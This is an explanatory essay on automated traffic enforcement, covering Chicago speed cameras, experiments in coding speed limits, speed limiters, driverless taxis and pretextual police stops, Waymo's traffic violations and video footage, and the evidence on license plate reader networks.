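Both findings can be true because one compares tickets with the drivers on a given road and the other compares them with where people live. Suppose a city has two cameras, and 1,000 cars pass each of them. On a wide road, 80% of the drivers are Black, and 10% of drivers of every race speed. On a narrow road, 20% of the drivers are Black, and 1% of drivers of every race speed. The cameras will issue 100 tickets on the wide road, 80 of them to Black drivers, and 10 on the narrow road, 2 of them to Black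 drivers. The tickets on each road match its mix of drivers, but Black drivers get about 75% of all the tickets while making up half of the traffic.

Chicago's roads differ in a similar way. ProPublica found that the city had spread its cameras roughly evenly among Black, Latino and white neighborhoods. It also found that the ten speed cameras issuing the most tickets for going at least 11 mph over the limit were all on four-lane roads, and six of them were in majority-Black census tracts. Of the ten issuing the fewest, eight were on two-lane streets and only two were in majority-Black tracts.

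A camera on West 127th Street, in a majority-Black neighborhood, monitors a four-lane road beside a steel plant. It led to 22,389 tickets in 2020 for speeds at least 11 mph over the limit. A camera on West Montrose Avenue, in a whiter and richer neighborhood, led to five. The speed limit is 30 mph at both, but West Montrose has two lanes, a concrete island for pedestrians and bright crosswalks, so drivers slow down there without thinking much about the camera.

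Late penalties add to the difference. A $100 ticket in Chicago can grow to $244 if the owner pays late. Researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago found that almost half of the tickets sent to low-income residents drew extra penalties, compared with 17% for upper-income residents. Rodney Perry, a business owner, told ProPublica that he got eleven camera tickets in 2021 and owed more than $700. The city clamped his Jeep, and he had to borrow from his sister to get it back.

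There is still a case for keeping the cameras. Black Chicagoans die in traffic crashes at twice the rate of white residents, according to a 2017 city report, so slowing cars on roads like West 127th Street could help the same neighborhoods that pay the most fines. The Illinois researchers found that speed cameras reduced the expected number of fatal and severe crashes by 15%. Narrowing the road might prevent even more of these crashes without fining anyone.

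Chicago also shows that cameras do not automatically replace police stops. It has one of the country's largest camera programs, yet traffic stops rose from under 200,000 in 2016 to over 570,000 in 2023. Levinson notes that more than half of the 2023 stops were for license plate, registration or equipment problems. Speed cameras do not address those problems. Joh's proposal also required police to make fewer stops, which Chicago's police did not do.

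### Coding a speed limit

The road, the camera's position and the software all affect who gets a ticket. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested the software's effect by asking 52 programmers to write programs that would issue speeding tickets. They gave every programmer the same data from a Toyota Prius's onboard computer, recorded during an hour-long commute, and the speed limits on the route.

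The programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks for the work, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The researchers asked one group to apply the letter of the law and a second to apply its intent, which could mean tolerating minor violations. A third group worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

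Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that, for the same trip, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Hartzog and colleagues wrote that at one ticket per reading, a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets in an hour. Police stationed at most two cars along the route on any day, and often none.

Speed limits don't specify how to count violations. If a sensor takes a reading every second and a car spends a minute above the limit, is that one offense or sixty? What if the driver drops below the limit for two seconds in the middle? A police officer who measures a car's speed once and pulls it over doesn't have to answer these questions, but a programmer who automates enforcement has to answer them in advance.

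Even a careful driver could have trouble with the strictest programs. With cruise control set exactly to the limit, the car still went over it on hills. When the researchers later asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under their own software, all refused except one, who would accept if she could add a secret exception for herself, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

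This was a small experiment with students who had no legal training, and some of the variation came from the different instructions. A city whose program issued 500 tickets to one driver for a single commute would soon have to fix it. Still, adding lawyers may not be enough to prevent errors. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) had teams turn law into software and found that even teams with legal experts mostly produced tools that gave incorrect advice and applied standards that were too harsh, and that the participants did not notice the errors.

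### Where the discretion goes

Automation leaves plenty of discretion, but officials exercise it earlier and apply it to everyone. Until March 2021, Chicago's speed cameras ticketed only drivers going at least 10 mph over the limit. The city then lowered the threshold to 6 mph, with a $35 fine for the newly covered speeds. Five of Perry's tickets were for going 6 or 7 mph over. The mayor said the change was about safety, while critics pointed out that it was part of the city budget.

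An officer who ignores drivers going 8 mph over the limit can change his mind for the next car, and nobody will know. Chicago's threshold for speed cameras was public, and the city council voted on it. This made enforcement more accountable, but the city still expanded the program after officials had seen early evidence of the racial disparities.

Legislators also decide where and when cameras may operate. Chicago allows speed cameras only near parks and schools. The one on West 127th Street qualifies because a bike trail crosses the road nearby, though reporters who watched the trail for half an hour saw no cyclists. New York's speed cameras used to operate only on weekdays during daylight. After the state allowed them to run around the clock in 2022, traffic deaths in areas with cameras fell by 25% during the added hours, according to Route Fifty's *Round-the-clock speed cameras improve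 safety in a city that never sleeps* (2023). The figure compares only two years, so part of the drop may be chance.

Private companies can set thresholds too. Joh describes a Connecticut car rental company that put GPS devices in its cars and charged customers $150 each time they drove faster than 79 mph for two minutes or more. The company chose the speed, the duration and the penalty, none of which matched the traffic code.

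A penalty that seems reasonable when officials rarely impose it can become a problem when a machine finds most violations. A Cato Institute research brief (2023) describes an experiment in which a city automated the detection of households that broke its water-use rules. The share of households fined rose from 0.1% to 14.3% under the same rules, even though violations fell by 17%.

Hartzog and colleagues argue that legislators wrote many laws assuming enforcement would be costly and incomplete, so a government that automates detection should leave room for human judgment later in the process. Human review would catch some absurd tickets. It would also restore some of the discretion that Joh wanted to remove, though a reviewer looking at a license plate has much less opportunity for bias than an officer looking at a driver.

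Public opinion on cameras is mixed. Joh cites a survey in which 83% of respondents favored red-light cameras. But some states have banned automated enforcement, and in 2015, 59% of voters in Arlington, Texas, supported a ban on red-light cameras. People may favor catching dangerous drivers but dislike being ticketed themselves.

### Devices that prevent speeding

A speed limiter acts before there is a violation to punish. EU Regulation 2019/2144 has required intelligent speed assistance in every new car sold in the EU since July 2024. The system works out the speed limit from road signs, a digital map or both. If the driver goes faster, it gives a warning, pushes back through the accelerator pedal or reduces engine power. The driver can override it by pressing harder on the pedal or switch it off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

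Drivers can still override the limiter and speed if they choose, so it mostly prevents accidental speeding. The override is also useful when the car gets the limit wrong. Hartzog and colleagues imagined a robotic car driving along a freeway at 15 mph because a repair crew had forgotten to take down an electronic construction sign.

Americans have rejected a stricter device before. In 1973, federal regulators required new cars to have an interlock that kept the car from starting until everyone in the front seat had buckled up. Congress banned such requirements a year later. Joh points out that an interlock would have kept Gail Atwater, whom police jailed over a seat belt violation, from driving off unbuckled.

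American states have instead begun to require limiters for people with a record of dangerous speeding. A Virginia law that took effect in July 2026 lets courts order them for some drivers convicted of reckless driving, and Washington State has passed a law that takes effect in 2029. In 2026, New York legislators considered a bill to require limiters for drivers with many camera violations. Cameras deter these drivers least. Some have collected hundreds of tickets, since each costs only $50, and others cover their plates so that the camera can't identify the car.

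Officials would still have to make such a law work. In 2020, New York's city council passed a law requiring drivers with 15 or more camera violations in a year to take a safe driving course or risk losing their cars. The cameras identified the worst offenders, but the city did little about most of them. It enrolled 1,605 drivers in the course, against a target of 5,000, and impounded the cars of only 1.7% of those who failed to comply, according to Vital City.

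The New York bill's limiter would also let a car go up to 5 mph over the limit. A driver could still go 40 mph in a 35 mph zone, and under *Whren* that is enough for a police officer to pull him over.

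## Driverless cars: fewer reasons for a stop, more cameras on the street

Orin Kerr predicts that self-driving cars will end pretextual stops because he assumes they will drive at exactly 55 mph where that is the speed limit. In The Volokh Conspiracy, he contrasted such cars with Joh's proposal for automatic tickets. Even if roads detected speeding and tickets were mailed out automatically, officers could still pull over a speeding driver when they thought a stop would help an investigation, but they couldn't use speeding as the reason if the car never sped.

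Driverless taxis already carry passengers in many American cities, so we can begin to check how well they obey the law and what happens when they don't. They also film the street and their own passengers. This footage gives police a new source of evidence, and in at least one case it gave them a new reason to stop a car.

### What the police stand to lose

To see how much traffic enforcement depends on how people drive, Woods counted the reasons Connecticut police gave for 2,117,951 stops from 2016 through 2019. About two-thirds were for moving violations, and speeding alone accounted for 28%. The last column of this table shows whether each reason could apply to a driverless taxi.

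| Reason for the stop | Share of stops | Could it arise with a driverless taxi? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving violations, such as speeding, phone use or running a stop sign | 66.4% | Yes, if the software makes a mistake |
| Registration and plates | 12.4% | Yes, if the company neglects the paperwork |
| Lights and other equipment | 9.3% | Yes, if the company neglects the car |
| Seat belts | 3.3% | Yes, if a passenger doesn't buckle up |
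| Driver's license and administrative offenses | 2.4% | Mostly no, because there is no driver |
| Window tint | 1.2% | Yes, unless legislators exempt such cars |
| Other | 5.0% | Unclear |

A company with good software and well-kept cars could avoid nearly all of these stops. Privately owned self-driving cars would probably give police more reasons for a stop than taxis do, because an owner might let the registration lapse or fail to replace a broken light. Police most often use non-moving violations like these as pretexts. Woods cites research from Nashville that found notably higher racial disparities in stops for non-moving violations than for moving ones.

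Some police chiefs and sheriffs have warned that losing pretextual stops would make it harder to catch criminals. Woods (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Police De-escalation*, replied that they were overlooking the safety of their own officers. Police would make fewer stops, and the cars' sensors would keep them from hitting officers at the roadside. Officers might no longer have to check licenses or deal with drunk drivers, and they would have fewer hit-and-runs to investigate. Of the 41 American officers who died in accidents on duty in 2019, 19 died in vehicle crashes and 16 were on foot when a vehicle struck them, according to FBI figures that Woods cites in his later article.

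The Supreme Court lets officers order people out of a car during a traffic stop partly because it considers stops especially dangerous for police. If driverless cars make stops safer, that justification weakens. Woods thinks courts already exaggerate the danger.

In *Automated Seizures* (2019), Joh considered the possibility of police stopping cars remotely. Police today have to get the driver to stop, but with a connected car they might instead send a command that makes it pull over by itself. Joh noted that people were already discussing remote stops as a desirable police tool, and asked how the law should treat a remote, automated seizure.

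A remote stop would presumably still be a seizure, since the passenger can't continue the journey, so police would still need a lawful reason. The practical limits would change more than the legal ones. Today an officer has to be near a car to pull it over, and can pull over only one at a time. With remote commands, one officer might be able to stop every car on a street. If police have a lawful reason other than a traffic violation, such as a description of a suspect's car, remote control could make stops easier than ever.

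### How well driverless cars obey the law

The best evidence on compliance comes from Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo's own analyses have found that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

But a car that avoids crashes can still break many rules. San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and July 17, 2026, according to city figures in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026). The fines came to $957,008, or about $115 each. The pace nearly doubled, from about 11 tickets a day in 2025 to about 21 a day in 2026. Fleet growth alone could explain the increase.

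For a company that size, $115 may be just a cost of picking people up in a crowded city. A human taxi driver also weighs parking rules against a passenger's convenience, but a company's decision applies to every car it runs. In Austin, 64 of Waymo's 83 tickets came from a single parking habit (Carscoops, *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit*, 2026), so one change to the software might have prevented most of them.

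California has no comparable count of moving violations because police there had no way to cite a car without a driver until July 2026. A low number of traffic tickets from before then would therefore not show that the cars had obeyed the law. In September 2025, for example, a Waymo made an illegal U-turn at a traffic light in front of officers in San Bruno, who could not cite it. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes that incident and one in Atlanta in which a Waymo failed to stop for a school bus.

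More serious problems on freeways were reported in November 2026. Three Waymos drove into a part of Highway 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that another tried to get around California Highway Patrol cars on I-280 in San Francisco on November 10. The officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. The same day, someone filmed a different Waymo driving around the city with a parking ticket still on its windshield.

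California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said that Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries, and that it was working with the state to resume service. Waymo also stopped using freeways in the rest of the country. It had been driving on them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

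The problem extends beyond California's freeways. In July 2026 the federal road safety regulator said it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded that companies fix it (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). One Waymo blocked an ambulance after a shooting outside an Austin bar.

In some of these failures, such as the U-turn, the car broke an ordinary rule of the road. In others, the cars failed to follow temporary instructions, such as a closed lane or a line of patrol cars. Kerr was thinking of speed limits, which are easy to code once the car knows what they are. Software that recognizes every way a police officer or a road crew might tell a driver to stop is harder to write.

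Even so, police may lose most of their power to make pretextual stops long before driverless cars obey every law. An imperfect car's mistakes are harder to anticipate than a human driver's, so an officer with a hunch about the passenger might have to follow it for a long time before seeing a violation.

### Who gets the ticket

The San Bruno officers could not write a ticket because a California traffic citation had to go to a person with a driver's license. Under Assembly Bill 1777 and the DMV's new regulations, which took effect on July 1, 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car commit a moving violation can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The manufacturer has to report the notice to the DMV, which reviews the incident, investigates if necessary, and decides what the company must fix. If the company can't fix the problem or its cars keep breaking the law, the DMV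 can restrict or suspend its permit.

According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the agency can limit a fleet's size, speed, operating area, and the weather it drives in, without taking every car off the road. Much of the enforcement discretion therefore moves from officers at the roadside to the DMV. An officer decides whether a human driver who strays into a construction zone gets a ticket or a warning, but it was state officials who decided that Waymo's violations formed a pattern and took its whole fleet off the freeways.

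This makes enforcement more visible in one way, because reporters cover a freeway ban and the company can dispute it in public. The notices are less visible, since the DMV does not appear to have published how many notices police have issued since July. A count would be hard to interpret without knowing how many miles the cars had driven and how often officers had let a violation go. A low number could mean that the cars drive well or that police don't think the paperwork is worth doing.

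When a driverless taxi makes a mistake, the passenger has broken no traffic law and has no license to hand over for it. The officer can send the notice to the company without speaking to the passenger.

But being able to cite the company doesn't bar police from stopping the car. *Whren* lets an officer stop a car for a traffic violation whatever the real motive, and courts may decide that a violation by software justifies a stop just as one by a driver does. Pearl therefore treats empty and occupied driverless cars as separate constitutional problems. UC Davis School of Law's *TechCrunch Quotes Professor Joh on Police Stops of Autonomous Vehicles* mentions that San Francisco police once tried to stop an empty car belonging to another company, Cruise, because its headlights were off. An officer has no one to question in an empty car, but stopping an occupied one also detains the passenger,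 and the officer could still look through the window and ask questions.

California made the manufacturer responsible because there was no driver to blame. That rule would be harder to apply to an AI agent that files taxes or buys things for someone, because a person usually gives it the task. Officials could hold the company responsible for the agent's mistakes, but they could also penalize the user, who might have asked for something illegal. Driverless taxis are a simpler case because a passenger chooses only the destination.

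The same California rules give officials some direct control over the cars. In an emergency, local officials can send manufacturers an electronic order that marks an area as off limits. Companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes, and no others may enter until the incident is over. They must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them a way to drive the car manually. (A geofence is a virtual boundary on a map. These orders use one to move cars, while a geofence warrant uses one to ask a company for records.)

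This rule is a limited version of what Joh described. It lets officials order a fleet to leave an area, but not stop a particular suspect's car. That makes sense at a fire or a shooting, where a robotaxi can block an ambulance. But if officials declared a protest a public safety emergency, the same order could keep people from reaching it by driverless taxi and turn back those already on the way.

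### If half the cars drive themselves

Driverless cars will share the road with human drivers for many years. Whether those drivers end up better or worse off depends largely on how the police use the time that driverless cars save them.

In a hypothetical town with 10,000 cars, all with human drivers, police make 1,000 traffic stops a year, or 10 for every 100 cars. Suppose half of these cars become driverless, police never stop them, and everyone else drives as before.

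| Hypothetical case | Total stops a year | Stops per 100 human-driven cars |
|---|---|---|
| All cars have human drivers | 1,000 | 10 |
| Half are driverless; police make as many stops as before | 1,000 | 20 |
| Half are driverless; police redirect half of the freed-up stops | 750 | 15 |
| Half are driverless; stops fall in line with violations | 500 | 10 |

If police make as many stops as before, each human driver's risk of being stopped doubles. If stops fall in proportion to violations, the town has half as many stops, but only people in driverless cars benefit, because anyone who still drives is as likely to be stopped as before.

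More generally, let *a* be the share of cars that are driverless and *k* the share of the freed-up stops that police redirect to human drivers. The stop rate for human drivers is then the old rate multiplied by 1 + *ka*/(1 − *a*). With *a* at one half and *k* at 1, the rate doubles, as in the table. If 90% of cars were driverless and police still made as many stops as before, the remaining human drivers would face ten times the old rate.

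Now suppose that 3,000 of the town's original drivers are Black and 7,000 are white, and that police stop both groups at the same rate. If 4,000 white drivers but only 1,000 Black drivers switch to driverless cars, Black drivers go from 30% of the people driving to 40%. If police keep making 1,000 stops, stops of Black drivers rise from 300 to 400 and stops of white drivers fall from 700 to 600, even though police still stop both groups at the same rate. If total stops fall to 500, both groups have fewer stops, but the Black share still rises to 40%.

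Woods expects something like this because wealthier people tend to get new technology first. He also suggests that as newer cars take over the driving, police might come to see an old car with a person at the wheel as suspicious in itself. Officers have testified in court that drug couriers favor older cars, and in one case that reached the Supreme Court, an officer said they liked older two-door General Motors cars because it was easy to hide things in them.

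Joh, who shares this worry, said in Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars Mean Cops Won't Have Excuses to Pull People Over* that richer people would instead face the searches of past trips that Kerr predicted. She wondered whether this split would make people think even less of the police.

Woods's prediction depends on most driverless cars being privately owned. He thought that was likely, but so far the cars have mostly been taxis. Someone who could never buy a driverless car may be able to pay for an occasional ride, so access could be less unequal than he feared, at least in cities with a taxi service. Access may be about as unequal as he feared in small towns and rural areas, where a fleet of taxis is less practical.

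It is hard to know what value of *k* is realistic. Studies that Woods cites found that local governments issue more traffic tickets when their revenue falls, so budget pressure could push it up. Having fewer violations to choose from won't do much to hold it down, because an officer could easily make as many stops as before with half as many drivers on the road. But police might not want to make as many stops. The steep declines in Saint Paul and Los Angeles suggest that departments don't try to keep the number constant. Woods would take police out of routine traffic enforcement altogether, which would prevent them from redirecting stops.

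Driverless cars are still too rare to test any of this. In a Pew Research Center survey published in July 2026, only 5% of Americans had ever ridden in one. Researchers who measure the effect later should count miles rather than cars, because a taxi that drives all day replaces far more human driving than a private car that is usually parked.

### What the cars record

The effect on traffic stops is mostly still to come, but police already use the cars' recordings. Waymo's cars have microphones and as many as 29 cameras, some of which film the passengers. The outside cameras cover every side of the car in daylight and low light. In 2025, video from one of them clearly showed a hit-and-run in Los Angeles and helped police investigate. During protests there that year against immigration raids, people vandalized Waymos, apparently because they feared that police would use the recordings. Neuman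 (2026), in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, reports that there is no evidence police did so.

Robotaxis complicate Joh's division between rich people whose data police search and poor people whom police stop, because they also film everyone they pass, including pedestrians, cyclists and people driving old cars. None of these people agreed to Waymo's terms, and most of them probably never think about being filmed.

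Waymo says it considers handing over footage only in response to a formal legal request. Co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana gave search warrants and court orders as examples and said the company reviews the scope of each request before releasing anything, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Says It Considers Footage Requests Through Formal Legal Process* (2026). A warrant requires probable cause, but other court orders can require less. Waymo's policy is also weaker protection than a constitutional rule because the company can change it. The Supreme Court took up a separate question in *Chatrie*, which was how far the Constitution protects location data.

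It is also hard to tell how often police make these requests. Google received nearly 290,000 government requests for user information worldwide in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some information in response to more than 80% of them. That total covers all its services, including Waymo, so the number for robotaxis could be anywhere from a handful to thousands.

A burglary in San Francisco shows how little evidence police sometimes get from a driverless car. Early in 2026, a man took a Waymo to a yoga studio, walked out with an armful of men's shorts, put them in the trunk of the waiting car, and rode away. In April, police served a warrant on Waymo for the rider's account information and for video from inside and outside the car. Waymo had already deleted the interior video, and the exterior video didn't help because the company blurs faces in it. The account information didn't lead police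 to a suspect either, perhaps because the rider had used stolen credentials or a disposable phone.

Two of these three obstacles were choices Waymo had made about privacy. The company does not publicly say how long it keeps video, so passengers can't tell how long their rides remain available to police. If police had asked sooner, they might have identified the man. Carscoops' *A Thief's Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching* contrasts this with a 2025 case in Los Angeles, where someone left the scene of a grocery store theft in a Waymo. Police caught up with the car, forced it over, and arrested the suspect without needing any recordings.

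### When the company calls the police

Two 15-year-olds were riding in a Waymo in San Mateo, California, in July 2026 when, police say, they drank alcohol and shot toy guns from the car. According to police, Waymo's systems detected the behavior, and the company disabled the car and called the department without being asked. The department then posted on Facebook: "Parents do you know where your teens are? @waymo does!"

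A police spokesperson told NPR that officers had received a report of someone firing a "firearm" from a moving vehicle and of passengers who might be intoxicated. They therefore made what police call a high-risk traffic stop. She said the teenagers could have left the disabled car before police arrived but had stayed inside. Officers released them to their parents without arresting them. Any charges would depend on the video from inside the car.

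Police made this stop without a traffic violation. They didn't need one, because a report of gunfire from a company that can see into the car would ordinarily give them reasonable suspicion. Kerr had records of past trips in mind, but in San Mateo the company watched the trip as it happened and decided itself when to involve the police.

It also came close to the remote stop Joh had in mind, except that Waymo, not the police, halted the car. That matters because the Fourth Amendment limits the government and generally doesn't apply to a company acting on its own initiative. Police would have needed a legal reason to order Waymo to stop the car, but when Waymo stops it on its own, they need one only for what they do after they arrive.

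Mawakana's statement about formal requests covers only how Waymo responds when police ask for footage. Here the company called 911 itself, which a passenger who knew only about that policy might not expect.

There is a good argument for allowing such calls. The security expert Bruce Schneier compared the cameras to a taxi driver looking in the rearview mirror and noted that many Uber cars also have a camera filming the back seat. A human driver who thought a passenger was firing a gun out of the window would call the police, and few people would object. Waymo may not have been able to tell that the guns were toys.

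The comparison with a taxi driver is weaker outside emergencies. A driver soon forgets most passengers, but a company can save the video and search it later. Irina Raicu, director of an internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, told NPR that people tend to think of a car as private when nobody else is in it. Alessandro Acquisti, a professor at MIT, was more worried that companies might use a duty to report crimes as an excuse to collect identifiable data indefinitely. He also doubted that passengers understand how companies will use the data.

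Waymo could answer part of this objection by publishing a list of the kinds of behavior that lead it to stop a car or call the police. A gunshot is an easy case. Harder cases are a passenger who smokes marijuana, rides without a seat belt, or carries something that looks like stolen goods. Police officers ignore a lot of minor lawbreaking, and human taxi drivers ignore even more. A company with cameras in every car would have to decide how much to ignore, and its decision would affect every passenger.

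### Using the car's data against a pretext

Drivers could also use such records to challenge the police. A dispute over whether a driver drifted out of a lane often comes down to the officer's word against the driver's. *Deprogramming Bias*, a law review note, proposes letting drivers use data from their cars to show that a stop was pretextual. Courts would then exclude evidence from any search that followed, with exceptions for cases such as a major threat to public safety.

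The note is mainly about the period when fully and partly autonomous cars share the road. Suppose an officer says he stopped a car for weaving, but the car's records show that its lane-keeping system was on and it stayed centered in its lane. A judge might reasonably doubt that weaving was the real reason for the stop. Many cars without full self-driving have lane-keeping systems, so the proposal could help people well before they stop driving.

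The data would help a driver most when there was no violation. Drivers can already argue that an officer had no probable cause for a stop, and a reliable log would strengthen that argument. But even if the log contradicts the officer, the stop may still be lawful under *Heien* if his mistake was reasonable. The log can also hurt the driver. If it shows the car going 41 in a 35 mph zone, it confirms the officer's stated reason, even if he really stopped the car because of the driver's race.

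The data could help that driver only if courts looked beyond the violation. They would have to ask, for example, whether the officer had let other cars pass at the same speed, which a single car's log can't show. They would also have to treat the answer as relevant, so the note asks the Supreme Court to change its approach to pretext. A state court could do this sooner under its own constitution, as Washington's Supreme Court did in *Ladson* in 1999, when few drivers had any such data.

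## License plate reader networks: effects on crime and patterns of misuse

License plate readers are cameras that record the plates of passing cars, with the place and time, in a searchable database. They often give police a partial log of where drivers have been, while few drivers have a log of their own trips detailed enough to contradict an officer. The cameras record every car, including those whose drivers obey every rule, so police don't need a violation to look one up.

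The best-known American network belongs to Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that installed its first camera in 2017. The company told The Washington Post that it has more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, and that the cameras record 20 billion plate scans a month (*How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*, 2026). That is an average of about 70 scans a month for each of the roughly 285 million vehicles registered in the United States.

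### How a network works

In San Diego, cameras on streetlights at 500 locations photograph the rear plates of passing and parked vehicles. Software reads the plate number and stores it with the time, date and location, and sometimes the car's make, model and color, according to the City of San Diego (2025).

The first is a live alert, sent when a reader detects a plate on the police's "hot list" of wanted or stolen plates. In Roseville, California, a dispatcher who receives an alert compares the photograph with the listed plate and asks the agency that listed it whether the car is still wanted. According to the Roseville Police Department, officers then look for the car and check the plate by eye before stopping it.

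The second is a search of past movements. An officer types in a plate number and sees where and when cameras recorded that car. Flock's customers can also search for cars that fit a description, such as white minivans with bumper stickers. Officers can run these searches without a warrant, though courts are still deciding whether the Fourth Amendment requires one.

Retention rules determine how far back a search can go. Roseville deletes its data after 60 days. Maine has a 21-day limit, but in Bangor another company's cameras kept data longer than that, and its technicians couldn't fix the problem, according to the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). (ALPR stands for automated license plate reader, and the institute is a law firm that is suing two cities over their cameras.)

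Sharing agreements determine how wide an area a search covers. Roseville shares its data with 37 agencies. A sheriff's deputy in Texas searched 83,000 Flock cameras for a woman who had allegedly had a medication abortion.

An alert affects only people whose plates are already on a hot list, while a search can reach anyone who drives. A city could delete all non-matching plates within minutes and still keep most of the benefit of alerts, but it would have almost no history to search, which many departments would consider a serious loss. Roseville uses its system more often for searches than for alerts.

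### Effects on crime

Two randomized experiments from around 2010 tested readers mounted on patrol cars. In one, Cynthia Lum and colleagues at George Mason University's Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy identified 30 hot spots of car theft in Alexandria and Fairfax County, Virginia, and randomly chose 15 of them for patrols with readers. Officers spent 30 minutes at a time in each hot spot, driving through it to look for stolen cars and often parking where a stolen car was likely to pass. The patrols did not significantly reduce crime. The researchers suggested that the patrols may have been too limited to have an effect, since only four officers took part, for 30 working days each.

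In the other experiment, Taylor, Koper and Woods (2012), in *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona*, compared an auto theft unit using readers, the same unit checking plates by hand, and ordinary patrols. With readers, officers checked eight times as many plates as by hand, found more stolen cars and made more arrests. But two weeks afterwards, only the places where the unit had checked plates by hand had less car theft than those with ordinary patrols. The researchers hadn't expected this. Perhaps thieves are more likely to notice an officer peering at plates than one driving past with a camera.

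We can learn little from either experiment about fixed cameras, which monitor a road day and night. *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (Koper and Lum, 2019) examines a network of nearly 100 of them in Charlotte, North Carolina. Police solved more car thefts and robberies after the cameras went up, especially in areas with many cameras. The improvement was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for other differences between cases.

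*Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*, a critical review of this research by the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, describes a more encouraging evaluation from Atlantic City, New Jersey. Shootings, car thefts and property crime fell after the city expanded its network. But the city had started another anti-crime program the same month, so the researchers couldn't tell which was responsible.

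The largest study is a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, two criminologists who used to be police officers. They describe it in City Journal, which is published by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that generally favors more policing. They used a vendor's records to find the month each of 216 agencies switched on its first fixed camera, then compared crime there with crime in well over a thousand agencies without the cameras. In the year after activation, vehicle theft fell by about 11% relative to the comparison group. Police cleared about 16% more thefts by arrest.

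A 16% increase would only raise the share of reported vehicle thefts that American police clear by arrest from 8.2%, the 2023 figure, to about 9.5%. Police also recovered no more of the stolen cars than before, although they found the typical recovered car about six hours sooner.

Clearances also began to rise a few months before the cameras came into use. Mourtgos and Adams explain that departments often buy cameras as part of a broader push against car theft, so the cameras can't account for all of the arrests. The same push could explain some of the drop in theft. They point out that other property crime did not fall as much, which is evidence against a general decline in crime. It doesn't rule out the effect of a campaign against car thieves, which would also be mostly limited to car theft.

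Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) adds that the drop was concentrated in places where theft had been worst. Flock supplied the installation data but says it did not fund the study or influence its results. Cameras may help most where there are more thieves to catch, but places with unusually high theft also tend to return toward their normal level with or without cameras. The comparison group should remove some of this effect, though perhaps not all if police bought cameras because theft had just spiked. The study is still the best evidence so far that fixed readers reduce car theft, and an 11% drop would be a real benefit. It did not examine violent crime.

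### Flock's 10 percent claim

Flock Safety advertises a far larger effect in *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve, Anyway?*, which puts the share of reported US crime "solved with Flock" at 10%, or 700,000 crimes a year. American police solve well under half of reported crimes, so Flock's cameras would have to be involved in a large share of the crimes they solve.

Flock Safety explains that the estimate comes from a regression combining FBI data with a survey of its own customers in the spring of 2023. Company employees did the study, and two outside academics oversaw it. One of them, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, told 404 Media in *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime* that he "would have done things much differently". He had concluded that police departments' records on the subject were too varied and incomplete for meaningful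 statistics.

The main problem, which better records would not fix, is that police can use a camera in a case they would have solved anyway. In a more recent Flock survey of nearly 700 agencies, more than 40% reported that Flock's technology was involved in recovering at least half of the stolen vehicles in their area. Yet Mourtgos and Adams found no detectable increase in the share of stolen cars that police recovered. Both findings could be true if the cameras mostly helped police find cars that would have turned up later. An estimate of how many crimes Flock solves must exclude those police would have solved without it, and surveys that ask officers whether they used the system can't measure that number.

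### Why most alerts can be wrong

Roseville police reviewed 1,427 alerts about stolen or felony vehicles and found that 1,011 of them, or 71%, were misreads. The share of all plates that the cameras misread could be much lower, because even a very accurate camera will produce mostly false alerts if almost none of the cars passing it are wanted.

Suppose 100,000 cars pass a group of cameras, and 20 of them are on the hot list. The cameras correctly flag 19 of the 20. They also misread one in every 2,000 of the other plates as a plate on the hot list, which adds 50 false alerts. Police therefore get 69 alerts, 72% of them false, even though the cameras raise no false alert for 99.95% of the cars that aren't on the list. The table shows how these results change if only the number of cars on the hot list changes.

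| Wanted cars per 100,000 | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 2 | 50 | 96% |
| 20 | 19 | 50 | 72% |
| 200 | 190 | 50 | 21% |

The error rate in Roseville is unknown because the department did not say how many plates its cameras had read. Some of the errors may have been technical. Carscoops (2026) reports that internal emails show Flock engineers working on recurring accuracy problems. Others may follow from a deliberate choice to send alerts for partial matches. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier) includes Flock's explanation that police want these alerts because witnesses sometimes remember only part of a plate. Alerting on partial matches catches more wanted cars but also produces more false alerts, so officers have to compare the plates themselves.

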